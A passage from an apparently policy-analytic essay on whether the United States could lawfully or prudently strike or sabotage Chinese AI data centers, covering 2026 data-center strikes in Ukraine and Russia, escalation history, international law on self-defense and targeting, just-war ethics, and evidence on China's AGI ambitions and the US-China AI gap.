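By then data centers were also being attacked in a second war. Russia stepped up its strikes on Ukrainian data centers and telecommunications in mid-September 2026. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thought the Kremlin was looking for another way to win after battlefield setbacks (quoted in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine's digital infrastructure*, 2026). From 23 September the attacks damaged or destroyed data centers belonging to at least eight Ukrainian companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers*.

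One of the companies was the web host MiroHost, whose Kyiv data center burned on the first day. Chris Stokel-Walker reports in Scientific American that only about one in 20 of its customers suffered, because the company had reserved spare capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia.

Ukraine retaliated in October. On the 8th, Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company's supercomputers* (2026) reported that drones had set fire to a data center in Sasovo, southeast of Moscow. It belongs to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. Nobody was hurt, but the data center stopped working completely. Martin counts three Yandex data centers knocked out that week, followed within days by one that the bank Sberbank was still building.

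The Yandex strikes are the closest case to what Stokes wants officials to consider. Russia has the world's largest stock of nuclear warheads. Two of Yandex's three AI supercomputers were at Sasovo, and Yandex had used both to train AI models, including its large language model, YandexGPT. It was not clear in the first days whether the machines had survived, but sanctions would make their Nvidia chips very hard to replace.

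Drones hit three of one company's data centers in a week, which suggests that the data centers were the targets. Tom's Hardware points out that the one in Sasovo occupies part of a machine-tool factory with customers in the defense industry, so the factory could have been the target there. That doubt would be reasonable if Sasovo were the only strike, but it is much weaker given the other two.

Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. This gives Hartung's critics only limited support, because the circumstances were unusually favorable to restraint. Russia and Ukraine had been at full-scale war for more than four years, and in June 2025 Ukraine had used drones to destroy bombers that Russia keeps for nuclear missions, without provoking a nuclear response. The data center strikes were a minor provocation by comparison. They also didn't threaten Russia's place in the world, because Russian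 AI was already far behind. Martin cites an estimate that it was three to five years behind and expects the strikes to have almost no effect on the global AI race. By contrast, an American attack on an AI project that Beijing believed would determine the balance of power this century would be the first fighting in a new war, and would come from a much stronger enemy than Ukraine.

### How far the quiet cases can be trusted

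Osirak and al-Kibar are the two clearest examples of a limited raid, outside active fighting between the attacker and the target, that the target did not answer with force. If every such raid had a 50 percent chance of starting a war, there would still be a one in four chance that neither of two raids started one. Even if each had a 78 percent chance, this would happen about one time in twenty. The two raids show that a strike does not always start a war, but Hartung did not claim that it does. They provide very little evidence about whether the risk is 5 percent or 50 percent.

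The record looks worse if it includes Israel's attack of June 2025, which started a war at once. Israel struck far more than nuclear sites, which could make the comparison less apt. But an attacker trying to reach data centers deep inside China might also have to hit air defenses and command posts, which would make the operation more like the 2025 attack than the raid in which eight jets bombed a reactor near Baghdad.

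Governments did not choose their targets at random, which makes the small sample more of a problem. Suppose leaders consider twenty strikes, ten with a 5 percent chance of starting a war and ten with a 50 percent chance. If they can tell which are which and carry out only the ten safer ones, a historian looking back would conclude that strikes rarely escalate. That would be true of the ten strikes that took place, but it would understate the danger of the others by a factor of ten.

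North Korea in 1994 fits this pattern well, because the fear of a general war weighed heavily against the raid. The American decision not to attack China's nuclear program in 1964 fits less well. Johnson's advisers worried about making an unprovoked attack, but they had also been told that a Chinese bomb would change little, so they had less to gain. In 1969 the Soviet Union may have wanted talks more than a strike. Leaders can also be too cautious, and nobody knows whether North Korea would have shelled Seoul over one reactor. The abandoned attacks are better evidence of what governments feared than of what would have happened.

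Fuhrmann and Kreps deal with part of the problem by counting attacks that governments seriously considered as well as those they carried out. This helps explain which governments consider striking, but it can't show what would have happened after the attacks that never took place.

China today is in most respects more like the targets that governments left alone. It has hundreds of nuclear warheads, missiles that can reach American cities, and conventional forces that could hit American bases within hours. The closest precedent for a conventional attack on a nuclear-armed state's nuclear program is from 1991, when Iraq fired missiles toward the Israeli reactor at Dimona. The missiles missed, and Israel did not retaliate, partly because the United States pressed it not to and was already bombing Iraq. If China were attacked, no outside power could restrain it in this way.

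## Whether rivalry in technology can be a lawful ground for force

Iraq did not retaliate for the Osirak raid, but the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the raid twelve days later. A strike can be illegal even if it does not start a war. International lawyers judge strikes under two separate bodies of law, one on when a state may use force and one on how armed forces must behave once they are fighting. Most of the 2026 commentary on data centers as targets deals with conduct during a war, while Stokes's scenario mainly concerns the right to start one.

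### When a state may use force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter requires members to refrain from "the threat or use of force" against another state's territory or political independence. The Charter has two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorize force, and Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs".

In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice reserved the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects. Sending armed bands across a border could qualify, but supplying weapons to rebels did not. The court also found that no rule limits how heavily a state may arm itself, except rules the state has accepted. If building missiles is not an armed attack, training a model that might help design them is even further from being one.

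In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that threatening force is illegal if using it would be. This complicates Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), because a state needs a legal justification for bombing a rival's data center even if it only threatens to do so.

Many governments and scholars think a state may also act just before an attack, though others insist on the wording of Article 51. The usual test for acting early comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, a steamboat that was carrying supplies to Canadian rebels. In December 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River into the United States and burned it. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, said Britain had to show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". It also had to show that it had done nothing excessive.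 A pre-emptive strike can sometimes pass this test, but a preventive one fails it almost by definition.

Suppose a Chinese company trains a model that is better than every American one at designing drones and finding flaws in computer networks. China has attacked nobody, so on a strict reading of Article 51 the United States has no right to use force. A lawyer who accepts Webster's test would want evidence that China had decided to attack and was about to do so, whereas the model's abilities show only what China could do. The United States would also have other options, such as repairing its own networks or negotiating.

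The answer would change if China used the model to disable American air traffic control and planes crashed. Most lawyers would probably call that an armed attack. The United States could then lawfully bomb the data center running the model if no milder measure would stop further attacks.

### Osirak and the attempt to stretch imminence

Israel told the Security Council that it had bombed Osirak in self-defense. In *Resolution 487* (1981), the Council called the raid a "clear violation" of the Charter, said Iraq was entitled to redress, and told Israel to refrain from further such acts or threats. It also recognized the right of all states to programs of "technological and nuclear development" for peaceful purposes. All fifteen members voted in favor, including the United States, according to the Council's voting record.

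The Security Council's 1981 resolution condemning Israel's strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor is the closest thing to a ruling on preventive strikes against a technology, but it does not settle the case of AI. The Council stressed that Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and that international inspectors had found its safeguards satisfactory. Nobody inspects Chinese AI laboratories in this way, but no treaty obliges China to let inspectors in, so the United States could not cite the lack of inspections as a violation. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, explained her vote by saying that Israel had broken the Charter because it had not exhausted peaceful means, which leaves open whether she would have considered the strike lawful if it had.

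The Security Council never condemned Israel's 2007 raid on Syria, but the lack of condemnation is weak evidence that other states accepted it. Neither government was willing to say what Israel had bombed, so other states had little to take a position on.

George W. Bush's administration tried to change the test of imminence in its National Security Strategy of September 2002. It argued that terrorists and hostile states could use weapons of mass destruction without the visible preparations, such as massing troops, that had once made an attack look imminent. The United States would therefore act "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". The administration called this pre-emption, although much of what it described was prevention.

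Close allies disagreed. Lord Goldsmith, the British attorney general, told Parliament in 2004 that states could use force against an imminent attack but not against a more remote threat. A panel appointed by the UN secretary-general reached a similar conclusion that year in *A More Secure World*. It accepted that some distant threats might justify force, but said that a state with good evidence of one should take it to the Security Council rather than act alone, because "allowing one to so act is to allow all." Even the United States based its legal case for invading Iraq in 2003 mainly on earlier Council resolutions, not on the new doctrine.

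### The argument for an exception

Hendrycks and Khoja base their self-defense claim on the idea that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war". The UN Charter's test for self-defense is an armed attack, not an "act of war", and a training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. But they could restate their argument in terms that many lawyers take seriously.

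The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of cyber operations by an international group of legal experts, drops the requirement that an attack be only moments away before a state may strike first. Most of its experts thought that a state may do so if its enemy is clearly committed to attacking and the state will otherwise lose its chance to defend itself effectively. If a superintelligence could disable America's nuclear forces in an afternoon, the last chance to prevent this might come months before the attack, while the system was still in training.

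This is a good argument for judging imminence by the remaining opportunities to stop an attack rather than by how soon it would come. The other condition still applies: the enemy must have committed itself to attack. A government that is training a model may have no plan to attack, and may not even know what the model will be able to do. Without that condition, the rule would permit an attack on any country that might become too strong to resist, and Britain could have invoked it against Germany's growing industry in 1900. The Global Times similarly warns of states labeling any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a "strategic threat".

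The rule would also currently work against the United States. American companies lead in AI, so China could claim that its own last chance was running out.

Advocates can reply that no earlier technology offered such a complete and rapid advantage, so states could make an exception for superintelligence alone. That exception would require a sign of danger that outsiders could recognize in time, and MAIM's defenders have not yet found one that its critics accept. Without an agreed sign, each government would decide for itself when its rival had gone too far.

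The law fits Yudkowsky's fear even less well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, invokes Article 51 to justify pre-emptive action against superintelligence projects anywhere. But if a laboratory lost control of its system by accident, no state would have attacked anyone. States can separately plead necessity when they face a grave and imminent danger that they cannot avert in any other way. The UN's International Law Commission concluded in 2001 that this plea cannot excuse violations of the most basic rules, which are usually taken to include the ban on aggression. Someone who expects extinction may have a strong moral argument for bombing the laboratory, but that argument fits no existing legal category.

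### Data centers as targets during a war

Once two states are at war, the same targeting rules bind both aggressor and victim. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* applies these rules to the Gulf strikes and leaves aside whether Iran had any right to use force there.

Under Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying or disabling it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. All other objects are civilian, and armed forces may not attack them. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined the Protocol, but the definition binds them as customary law.

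A data center that stores military intelligence, supports the planning of operations or runs targeting software would normally pass both tests. The data center itself has to serve the armed forces, so a contract between its owner and an army is not enough, and neither is storing personnel records for government park rangers.

Training is harder to classify. According to Just Security, a data center is a target only if it is in military use now or its owner plans to use it that way. Having trained a model that the military now uses elsewhere is not enough. A data center training a weapons-control model for the army would probably qualify. One training a general model that the army might adopt later is much more doubtful, because its military contribution must be "actual and discernible, not merely hypothetical or speculative". Hartung's objection to striking computers for their possible future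 use therefore has some legal basis even in wartime.

An attacker that is unsure whether a building is a military target must treat it as civilian, under the prevailing view. It must also resolve that doubt before attacking, so Iran could not lawfully strike the Amazon sites to find out what they did for the enemy. Just Security's legal analysis does not conclude whether the strikes were lawful, because nobody has published enough about what the sites were doing.

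A data center may still be a lawful target even if it has backups. UNIDIR says that an attacker should assess the military advantage without regard to backup facilities. Just Security also says that destroying one copy of military data can bring a definite advantage, but that the advantage is small if other copies survive. A small advantage makes it harder to justify much harm to civilians.

Other commentators accept that military use can turn a commercial site into a target. Buzatu (2026), in *Bombing Clouds*, says that data centers supporting military AI may qualify in some circumstances, and The Intercept (2026) suggests that server farms may now have the same status as factories that build bombs and warplanes. SMEX, a digital rights group in Lebanon, says that data centers should not be lawful targets, but it also urges governments and companies to take precautions to keep them from becoming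 targets, which implies that they could.

#### Shared use

Suppose 5% of a building's servers run an army's air defenses and the rest serve banks and hospitals. The whole building is then a military objective, but the attacker must still consider whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Lawyers disagree about what to count in that comparison.

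The United States and Israel consider the data center a single military target, so they do not count damage to the banks' and hospitals' servers inside it as civilian harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks the attacker must count it. Both sides would count deaths in and around the building, and foreseeable deaths at hospitals that lost their records. Neither would count the mere inconvenience of a failed bank payment. Whether the loss of civilian data counts as damage in its own right remains unsettled.

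The attacker must also take feasible precautions to reduce the harm. In the Red Cross's view, this could mean using a cyberattack to cut off the air defense servers, or hitting only the hall that houses them. The defending state also has duties, such as keeping military data, where it can, out of buildings that serve civilians. Just Security cites as examples South Korea's separate data center for defense and the portable data centers that Amazon makes for the Pentagon. Lawfare advises companies to separate military from civilian infrastructure where feasible and to make the civilian nature of their operations known.

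Separating military from civilian uses would be difficult for the AI projects in Stokes's scenario, because a government that took AGI seriously would probably want its armed forces to use the same model as everyone else. UNIDIR also warns that an army's cloud services may run in a neutral country, so attacking them could widen the war. It adds that the civilian engineers who keep the machines working might lose their protection if their work amounted to taking a direct part in the fighting.

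#### A lawful target is not a reason for war

A Chinese data center with military uses would be a lawful target only in a war or in lawful self-defense. The following table applies both bodies of law to invented cases.

| Situation | May the United States begin using force? | May it hit the data center? |
|---|---|---|
| Peace. A Chinese company trains a commercial model. | No | No |
| Peace. The Chinese army trains a targeting model. | No | No, although it could become a lawful target in a war |
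| A Chinese attack is imminent, and the data center will direct it. | Yes, if one accepts pre-emption | Yes, with precautions and without excessive civilian harm |
| The countries are at war. The data center has only civilian uses. | The war has already begun | No |

An American raid that killed nobody and hit only military servers could comply with the rules on targets and still be an act of aggression.

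### Sabotage and theft

Stokes expects cyberattacks to be less provocative than bombs. According to Dir.bg, he writes that states already accept them to some extent as normal practice below the threshold of war. This fairly describes how governments behave, but the legal threshold depends on an attack's effects.

The examples of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues give fall on different sides of the threshold for a use of force. Corrupting a model's weights destroys work without breaking anything physical, and most lawyers would hesitate to call that a use of force. Disabling the cooling so that thousands of chips burn out looks much more like one. Some of the experts behind the Tallinn Manual thought that Stuxnet even amounted to an armed attack, because it damaged centrifuges.

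Most states think that a minor use of force gives the victim no right to respond with force, but the United States has long claimed that right against any illegal use of force. If American malware burned out Chinese chips, China could cite the American legal position to justify a military response.

Sabotage that stays below the level of force can still be illegal, because states may not coerce one another over matters that each is free to decide for itself. Wrecking a country's training runs to make its government abandon its AI policy could well violate that rule. A state may sometimes take otherwise unlawful steps, called countermeasures, against a state that has wronged it. But developing AI is not a wrong under international law, so China's AI program alone would not justify countermeasures.

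Stokes justifies stealing China's AGI, legally and morally, by pointing to China's own alleged thefts. In April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that entities mainly in China were stealing American AI through "industrial-scale distillation campaigns", as The Straits Times' *China stealing US AI technology, accuses White House official* reported. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, and AI developers often do it with their own models. Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies of illicitly distilling its chatbot Claude.

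This legal argument is weaker than it looks. Countermeasures must be aimed at getting a state to stop its wrongdoing, and stealing a model permanently would look more like compensation or revenge. They must also respond to a wrong by the state itself, and it isn't clear that the Chinese government was behind what these companies allegedly did. But Stokes may not need the argument, because international law has no general ban on peacetime spying, although the spies would be breaking Chinese law. Reverse engineering a legally obtained product is often lawful too.

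The moral side of his argument is stronger, since a country that ignores a norm can hardly complain when others do the same. But the United States has traditionally distinguished spying for national security from stealing trade secrets to benefit companies. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping each said their governments would not engage in commercial cyber theft. If American agencies passed a Chinese model to American AI companies, Washington would give up that distinction and much of its complaint about distillation. Even so, theft is far easier to defend than a strike, because copying a model doesn't destroy the data center or kill anyone.

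### Authorization by treaty or by the Security Council

The Security Council could lawfully approve a strike that no state may carry out alone. Under Chapter VII of the Charter, it can authorize force against a "threat to the peace" even if no one has attacked. In 2004 it declared the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons such a threat, and it could say the same of superintelligence. A resolution needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are permanent members and could each veto a strike on their own projects, but the Council could still act against a rogue project in a small country.

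The draft treaty tries to create another legal basis for force by having its members agree that protective actions meeting its requirements are not acts of aggression. States can consent to foreign force on their own territory, and there is some precedent for consenting in advance. Members of the African Union have given it a right to intervene in a member state in cases of genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. But a treaty cannot take away the rights of a country that never signed it, and members' duties under the UN Charter override their duties under any other agreement. A coalition that bombed an outsider would still need the Security Council's approval or a genuine claim of self-defense.

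The precedents that accompany the draft show the same gap. One is Chapter VII, and another is the action against Iraq's weapons programs in the 1990s, which began with Security Council resolutions. The draft also cites the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025, which were carried out without the Council's authorization.

### The ethics of preventive war

The law could be wrong, or too rigid for a new kind of danger. The philosopher Michael Walzer argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that Webster's test was too strict. He allowed a state to strike first if its enemy clearly intended to harm it and was actively preparing to do so, and if waiting would greatly increase the risk. He thought Israel met these conditions in 1967, when it attacked Egypt after weeks of Egyptian threats and troop movements.

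Walzer rejected wars fought to stop a rival from growing stronger, because a country that has only gained strength has not yet wronged anyone. European governments had long defended such wars as preserving the balance of power, arguing that they would lose less by fighting early than by fighting late. Walzer replied that power is always shifting and leaders are bad at predicting what others will do with it, so accepting this reasoning would lead to war after war.

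The case for striking a Chinese AGI project is strongest on his third condition, because waiting could be very dangerous if the advocates of a strike are right about the technology. It is much weaker on the other two. Stokes himself finds China's intentions mixed, and a data center that could serve drug research as easily as warfare is weak evidence of preparation for an attack.

David Luban, a philosopher of law, argues in *Preventive War* (2004) that Walzer's line is too restrictive. He shares the worry that a general permission would make war too common, since two rivals could each see the other as a future threat. But he thinks a threatened state may attack a "rogue state" that is building up dangerous weapons and has a militaristic outlook, an ideology that favors violence, and a record of using it.

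Luban asks which rule would have the best results if every state followed it. Suppose, for example, that over a century twenty countries overtake their rivals in some important technology, and two of them would use their lead to start a war. A rule that allows preventive war would produce twenty wars in order to stop two. Even if prevention always worked, the rule would break even only if the two wars it stopped were ten times as bad as the wars it caused. Believers in superintelligence think the ratio is far higher. They would still have to show that leaders can tell which technology is the exception, because the leaders in the other eighteen cases would also have thought they faced one.

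Luban's narrower permission would avoid many of those wars, but it fits China poorly. China has threatened Taiwan and clashed with several neighbors, but it has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. The United States has fought several since then, so Beijing could easily argue that the permission fits the United States better.

Another philosopher, Jeff McMahan, asks in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* (2006) what the people killed in a preventive attack have done to lose their right not to be killed. In ordinary self-defense, the attacker is usually responsible for the threat. The technicians at a Chinese data center would have threatened nobody and might not know what the model was for. Anyone who wants to bomb the data center must argue that the danger is great enough to justify killing innocent people. That requires much stronger evidence than a rival's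 lead in AI.

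## Whether AI competition is a military threat

Some critics of a strike think there is no military threat to stop. As they see it, China and the United States are competing to build and sell a useful technology, and a country that falls behind loses money and influence but has not been attacked. People who favor tougher measures reply that AI could decide wars.

People disagree partly because "threat" can mean what a country is able to do or what it intends to do. The political scientist J. David Singer suggested in 1958 that governments in effect multiply a rival's estimated capability by its estimated intent. That is why the US government worries about Chinese data centers and not British ones. Military planners often give capability more weight anyway, because a new leader can quickly change a country's intentions, while a defense takes years to build.

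### A technology with mostly civilian uses

AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and most of its users are civilians. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), testimony to a congressional committee, the China analyst Kyle Chan said that China's national AI programs are meant to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, drug discovery, education and government services. Much everyday use is more trivial. Over the 2026 Lunar New Year holiday, Chinese technology companies promoted their chatbots with gifts of money, and Tencent's chatbot passed 50 million daily users.

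That last figure comes from another CNAS report, *Red Lines* (2026), by Daniel Remler, a former State Department adviser on AI. The report also contains the best reply to the argument. Remler thinks the line between civilian and military means little in China. A 2017 law requires every organization and citizen to help the intelligence services, and a policy called military-civil fusion is supposed to pass commercial advances on to the armed forces. Remler concedes that this works slowly in practice, but he says no Chinese company could refuse a request from the Communist Party. China's armed forces want to use AI to make decisions faster, which could shift the balance in a war over Taiwan.

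This is a good reason to expect the Chinese military to have capable AI, but a much weaker reason to treat any particular data center as part of the military, because a company that must help if asked may not be helping. A Chinese planner could make a similar argument about American data centers, since the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025.

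Armed forces are already using AI in combat. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the war with Iran, said in March 2026 that AI tools were sorting through large amounts of data in seconds, and that people still decided what to shoot. Journalists have reported since 2023 that the Israeli army used AI to pick targets in Gaza, although a TechRadar article claims that only the United States has used it to help coordinate bombing. No public evidence supports the article's claim that Iran's attacks on the Amazon data centers knocked American military capabilities offline.

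Most AI is civilian, but the rest can still be dangerous. Governments worry about the small share of uranium that could go into bombs, even though most uranium goes to power stations. Still, because most AI is civilian, an army's use of some AI products does not justify treating the whole industry as a military threat. A government that fears Chinese targeting software has a reason to watch the units that use it and to prepare to disrupt it in a war. It would need a further reason to destroy computers that a drug company is also using for its experiments.

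### How AGI would turn into power

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the competition is a matter of survival. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage". In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article for Marine Corps University Press, Zweibelson (2026) expects AI to exceed human abilities within about a decade, and to disrupt war and strategy immediately and totally when it does. Many strategic planners think the first country to reach AGI will start a "hundred-year dynasty", according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an analysis by Barath Harithas for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

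Stokes disagrees with them, although the press portrayed him as wanting to bomb China over AGI. In his CNAS report, he argues that AGI gives a state power only if the state can use it at a reasonable cost. The table lists the five ways he identifies that AGI could shift the balance of power and adds examples of what each would require besides AGI.

| Stokes's mechanism | What it would take besides AGI |
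|---|---|
| Economic growth | Power stations, factories, building permits and customers |
| Influence over information | People abroad who use the country's systems and believe them |
| New military capabilities | Tested weapons, in large numbers, with trained crews |
| Misalignment or loss of control | Nothing more, but the country that built the system might suffer first |
| Political effects | A government that keeps public support while many people lose their jobs |

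Only the third of these is directly about weapons. The country that reaches AGI first also might not gain the most from it. China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, according to Chan, while American AI companies were warning that they would run short of electricity. If growth from AGI depends on how quickly a country can build things, China might gain more from getting it second than the United States would from getting it first.

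Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, takes a similar view of the military side. In *The Path of Most Resistance* (2025) she classes AGI, like the internet, as an information technology that has no military effect until someone connects it to hardware or infrastructure. She thinks AGI could still bring a strategic surprise, but only through such a connection. For example, a nuclear-armed state might let AGI analyze its early-warning data, and its commanders might then act on a conclusion that nobody can check. The state would be creating this serious danger itself, and a foreign missile strike would be especially dangerous while its commanders relied on such a system.

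The evidence from war so far favors the skeptics. The United States had far better AI, aircraft and missiles than Iran in 2026, yet months of fighting did not make Iran accept American terms. But that AI helped people sort data, so the war is weak evidence about a system that could do the work of every weapons engineer in the country.

The best reply to Stokes and Dumbacher is that AGI might also speed up the slow steps. Suppose one country gets AGI seven months before its rival, and each would need three years to turn an AGI's designs into new weapons. By the time the leader's weapons are ready, the rival will have had more than two years to prepare a defense with its own AGI. If AGI cuts the three years to three months, the leader still gets its weapons seven months before the rival does, but they will be ready four months before the rival has AGI at all.

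The delay is most likely to be this short for cyberattacks, because the targets are already online. Dumbacher notes that hackers have already attacked American pipelines and water plants. For ships, missiles and factories, the delay would probably be much longer, at least until AGI had built the robots to build them. Even a weapon that arrived before the rival could respond would have to overcome the rival's nuclear deterrent to decide a war.

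### What China wants

Stokes considers four interpretations of China's approach to AGI and concludes that a messy, still developing mix of all four fits best. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy, suggests in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* that anyone who asks whether China takes AGI seriously should first say what they mean by AGI and whom they mean by China. Her example is an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai, whose owners advertise that it is all about bubbles. Her advice is useful because Chinese leaders, companies, research institutes and officers seem to want different things.

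#### The leadership

Chan thinks Chinese policymakers want AI that makes the rest of the economy more productive, and are not trying to achieve AGI. AEI's *China's AI Strategy* reports that when the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, held a study session on AI in April 2025, the official message was to keep an "application-oriented" approach. A national plan that August set adoption targets of 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The Chinese crash program that Chan compares to the Manhattan Project is meant to make the country self-sufficient in computer chips, not to achieve AGI.

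RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) agrees that officials in Beijing talk about AI in more practical terms than American officials do, but adds that they want it for military as well as economic purposes. China's leaders could want AI to improve their missiles even if they had no interest in AGI.

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues the opposite, that the Chinese Communist Party wants both frontier breakthroughs and wide adoption, and treats the two as supporting each other. *Wuhan's AI Development*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), likewise says that the United States and China are in a race to AGI and that China's national government shares the goal.

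Much of this disagreement is about one Chinese term, 通用人工智能. It can mean AGI in the American sense, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, which describes any model that handles many tasks. A plan that promotes it might aim to build a machine as capable as a person, or it might be an ordinary industrial policy for chatbots. In *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence*, CSET researchers who have studied thousands of Chinese documents warn against reading too much into the wording. They note that the computer scientist Pei Wang proposed the term for what his colleague Ben Goertzel was calling AGI. This shows that Chinese researchers know what AGI is, but officials who wrote a plan some twenty years later may have meant something looser. Readers have to judge the meaning from the rest of each document, and most of the targets in the national plans concern AI adoption.

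#### Companies and institutes

Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they want to build AGI. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* cautions that such statements often express one executive's opinion, and that people inside the same company may disagree about what the term means.

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence is a clearer case. The state helped set it up in 2020, and it openly aims at AGI, according to CSET. But it has chosen not to build the giant language models that American companies rely on. Other CSET reports describe similar efforts. *China's Embodied AI* covers state support for AI in robots and drones, partly as a route to AGI, and *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* covers research that imitates the brain.

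This evidence poses problems for both sides. The Chinese state funds an institute devoted to AGI, so it is hard to argue that it has no interest in the technology. But if its official interest lies largely in robots and brain-like systems, bombing China's biggest data centers could disable many commercial chatbots while much of that research continued.

#### The armed forces

In January 2025 the Chinese military's official newspaper, PLA Daily, published an article on AGI and war by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defense University. Hu, who has held the rank of major general, was the chief designer of the military's first large computer war-gaming system. The article spells out the Chinese term once and then uses the English abbreviation AGI, so there is little doubt that it refers to artificial general intelligence.

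They expected AGI to speed up weapons research and favor the attacker, making a first strike the best defense. They told readers to consider how to guard against an enemy's surprise attack using AGI. They also wondered whether people could control a system more intelligent than themselves, and insisted that humans make the final decisions.

The article shows that some senior people in the Chinese military take AGI seriously and have reached the same dangerous conclusion about striking first as some of their American counterparts. But it appeared in a discussion section and did not order or fund anything. There was little visible follow-up, and Chinese military writing has since dealt mostly with practical matters, such as how to use DeepSeek's models.

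China could have a secret AGI program. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence of a state-led push for AGI, but he acknowledged that he could not see into China's defense sector. Public documents can't settle whether China has such a program. They can only show that those who claim its government is racing have not yet proved it.

The best-known official call for a national AGI program came in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its top recommendation. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI. The commission's 793-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, in the passages that recommend the program, and offers no evidence for Helberg's claim. The Wire China's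 *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) argues the opposite.

Even if all this is right about China today, it gives limited reassurance about 2030. Stokes thinks AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, and a leadership that saw American companies succeed could change its policy within weeks. The evidence on intent is still a good argument against a strike now, and against claims that a Chinese project must already be close.

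### The gap, and whether there is a finishing line

Unlike a race, AI competition may have no finish line. If progress is gradual and others can copy each advance within months, no state wins permanently, and a state that is behind has little reason to panic.

Most current measurements put China some months behind the United States. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, with a gap of between four and fourteen months. Chan told Congress in April that China lagged by "several months or more". In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, written after the September 2026 calls to slow AI development, Qian reports that Epoch's index still shows China far from catching up.

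The gap in computing power is wider. CSIS projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, and that the American chips would also be more powerful. Four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to Chan, while Alibaba, one of China's biggest AI companies, planned to invest about $53 billion over three years.

Qian also examines the advantages that are supposed to let China overtake, and finds most of them exaggerated:

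- Some prominent researchers have gone home to China, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025.
- China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity can't replace the advanced chips that China lacks.
- Chinese text makes up only about 1.1 percent of the web, so companies in both countries train on much the same, mostly Western, material.

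China has kept up as well as it has partly by using its chips efficiently and partly by copying. Chinese companies have trained models on the answers of American ones, though Chan says this explains only part of their progress. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* points out that software is easier to copy than the hardware and skilled people behind it. A follower may therefore be able to match existing models without being able to build more advanced ones.

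The argument from copying counts against Stokes's scenario, in which China makes a surprise breakthrough. If Chinese companies can match an American advance in seven months with a third of the chips, American companies should be able to match a Chinese one at least as fast. A strike would then risk nuclear war to prevent the United States from being behind for about half a year.

The first of two serious replies is that AGI might speed up research so much that nobody could catch the leader. Suppose the leading company's progress becomes ten times faster once AGI does its research, and its rival gets AGI seven months later. By then the leader will have made 70 months' worth of progress at the old pace, or almost six years. This is the best argument that a finishing line exists, but it depends on a tenfold speedup, which nobody has observed. Research also needs experiments, and experiments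 need chips, which AGI can't produce instantly. If progress became only twice as fast, the leader would be 14 months ahead at the old pace, equal to the largest gap Epoch has recorded.

The other reply is that the measured gap could be wrong. Harithas argues that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one company to match the Americans, which he thinks it can do for now. It could hide a large cluster in an industrial area that already uses a lot of electricity, such as near an aluminum smelter, and the United States might learn of a major advance only one or two years later. But he also expects the largest training runs to need millions of chips by 2030, which would be much harder to gather. And if a breakthrough stayed hidden for two years, no one could strike it in time.

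When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need before it could safely slow down, nobody had a clear answer. This weakens the claim that the competition is a military threat, because if seven months is too little and nobody can say whether two years would be enough, the supposed threat no longer depends on anything China has done.

### Whether it is an arms race

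ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* quotes Doug Burgum, the US interior secretary, warning of an "AI arms race". Specialists objected to the phrase years earlier. In *The frame problem* (2019), Heather Roff, who works on the ethics of military technology, argued that AI is not a weapon but something that can improve many products, a few of which are weapons. She also feared that talk of an arms race would make conflict more likely.

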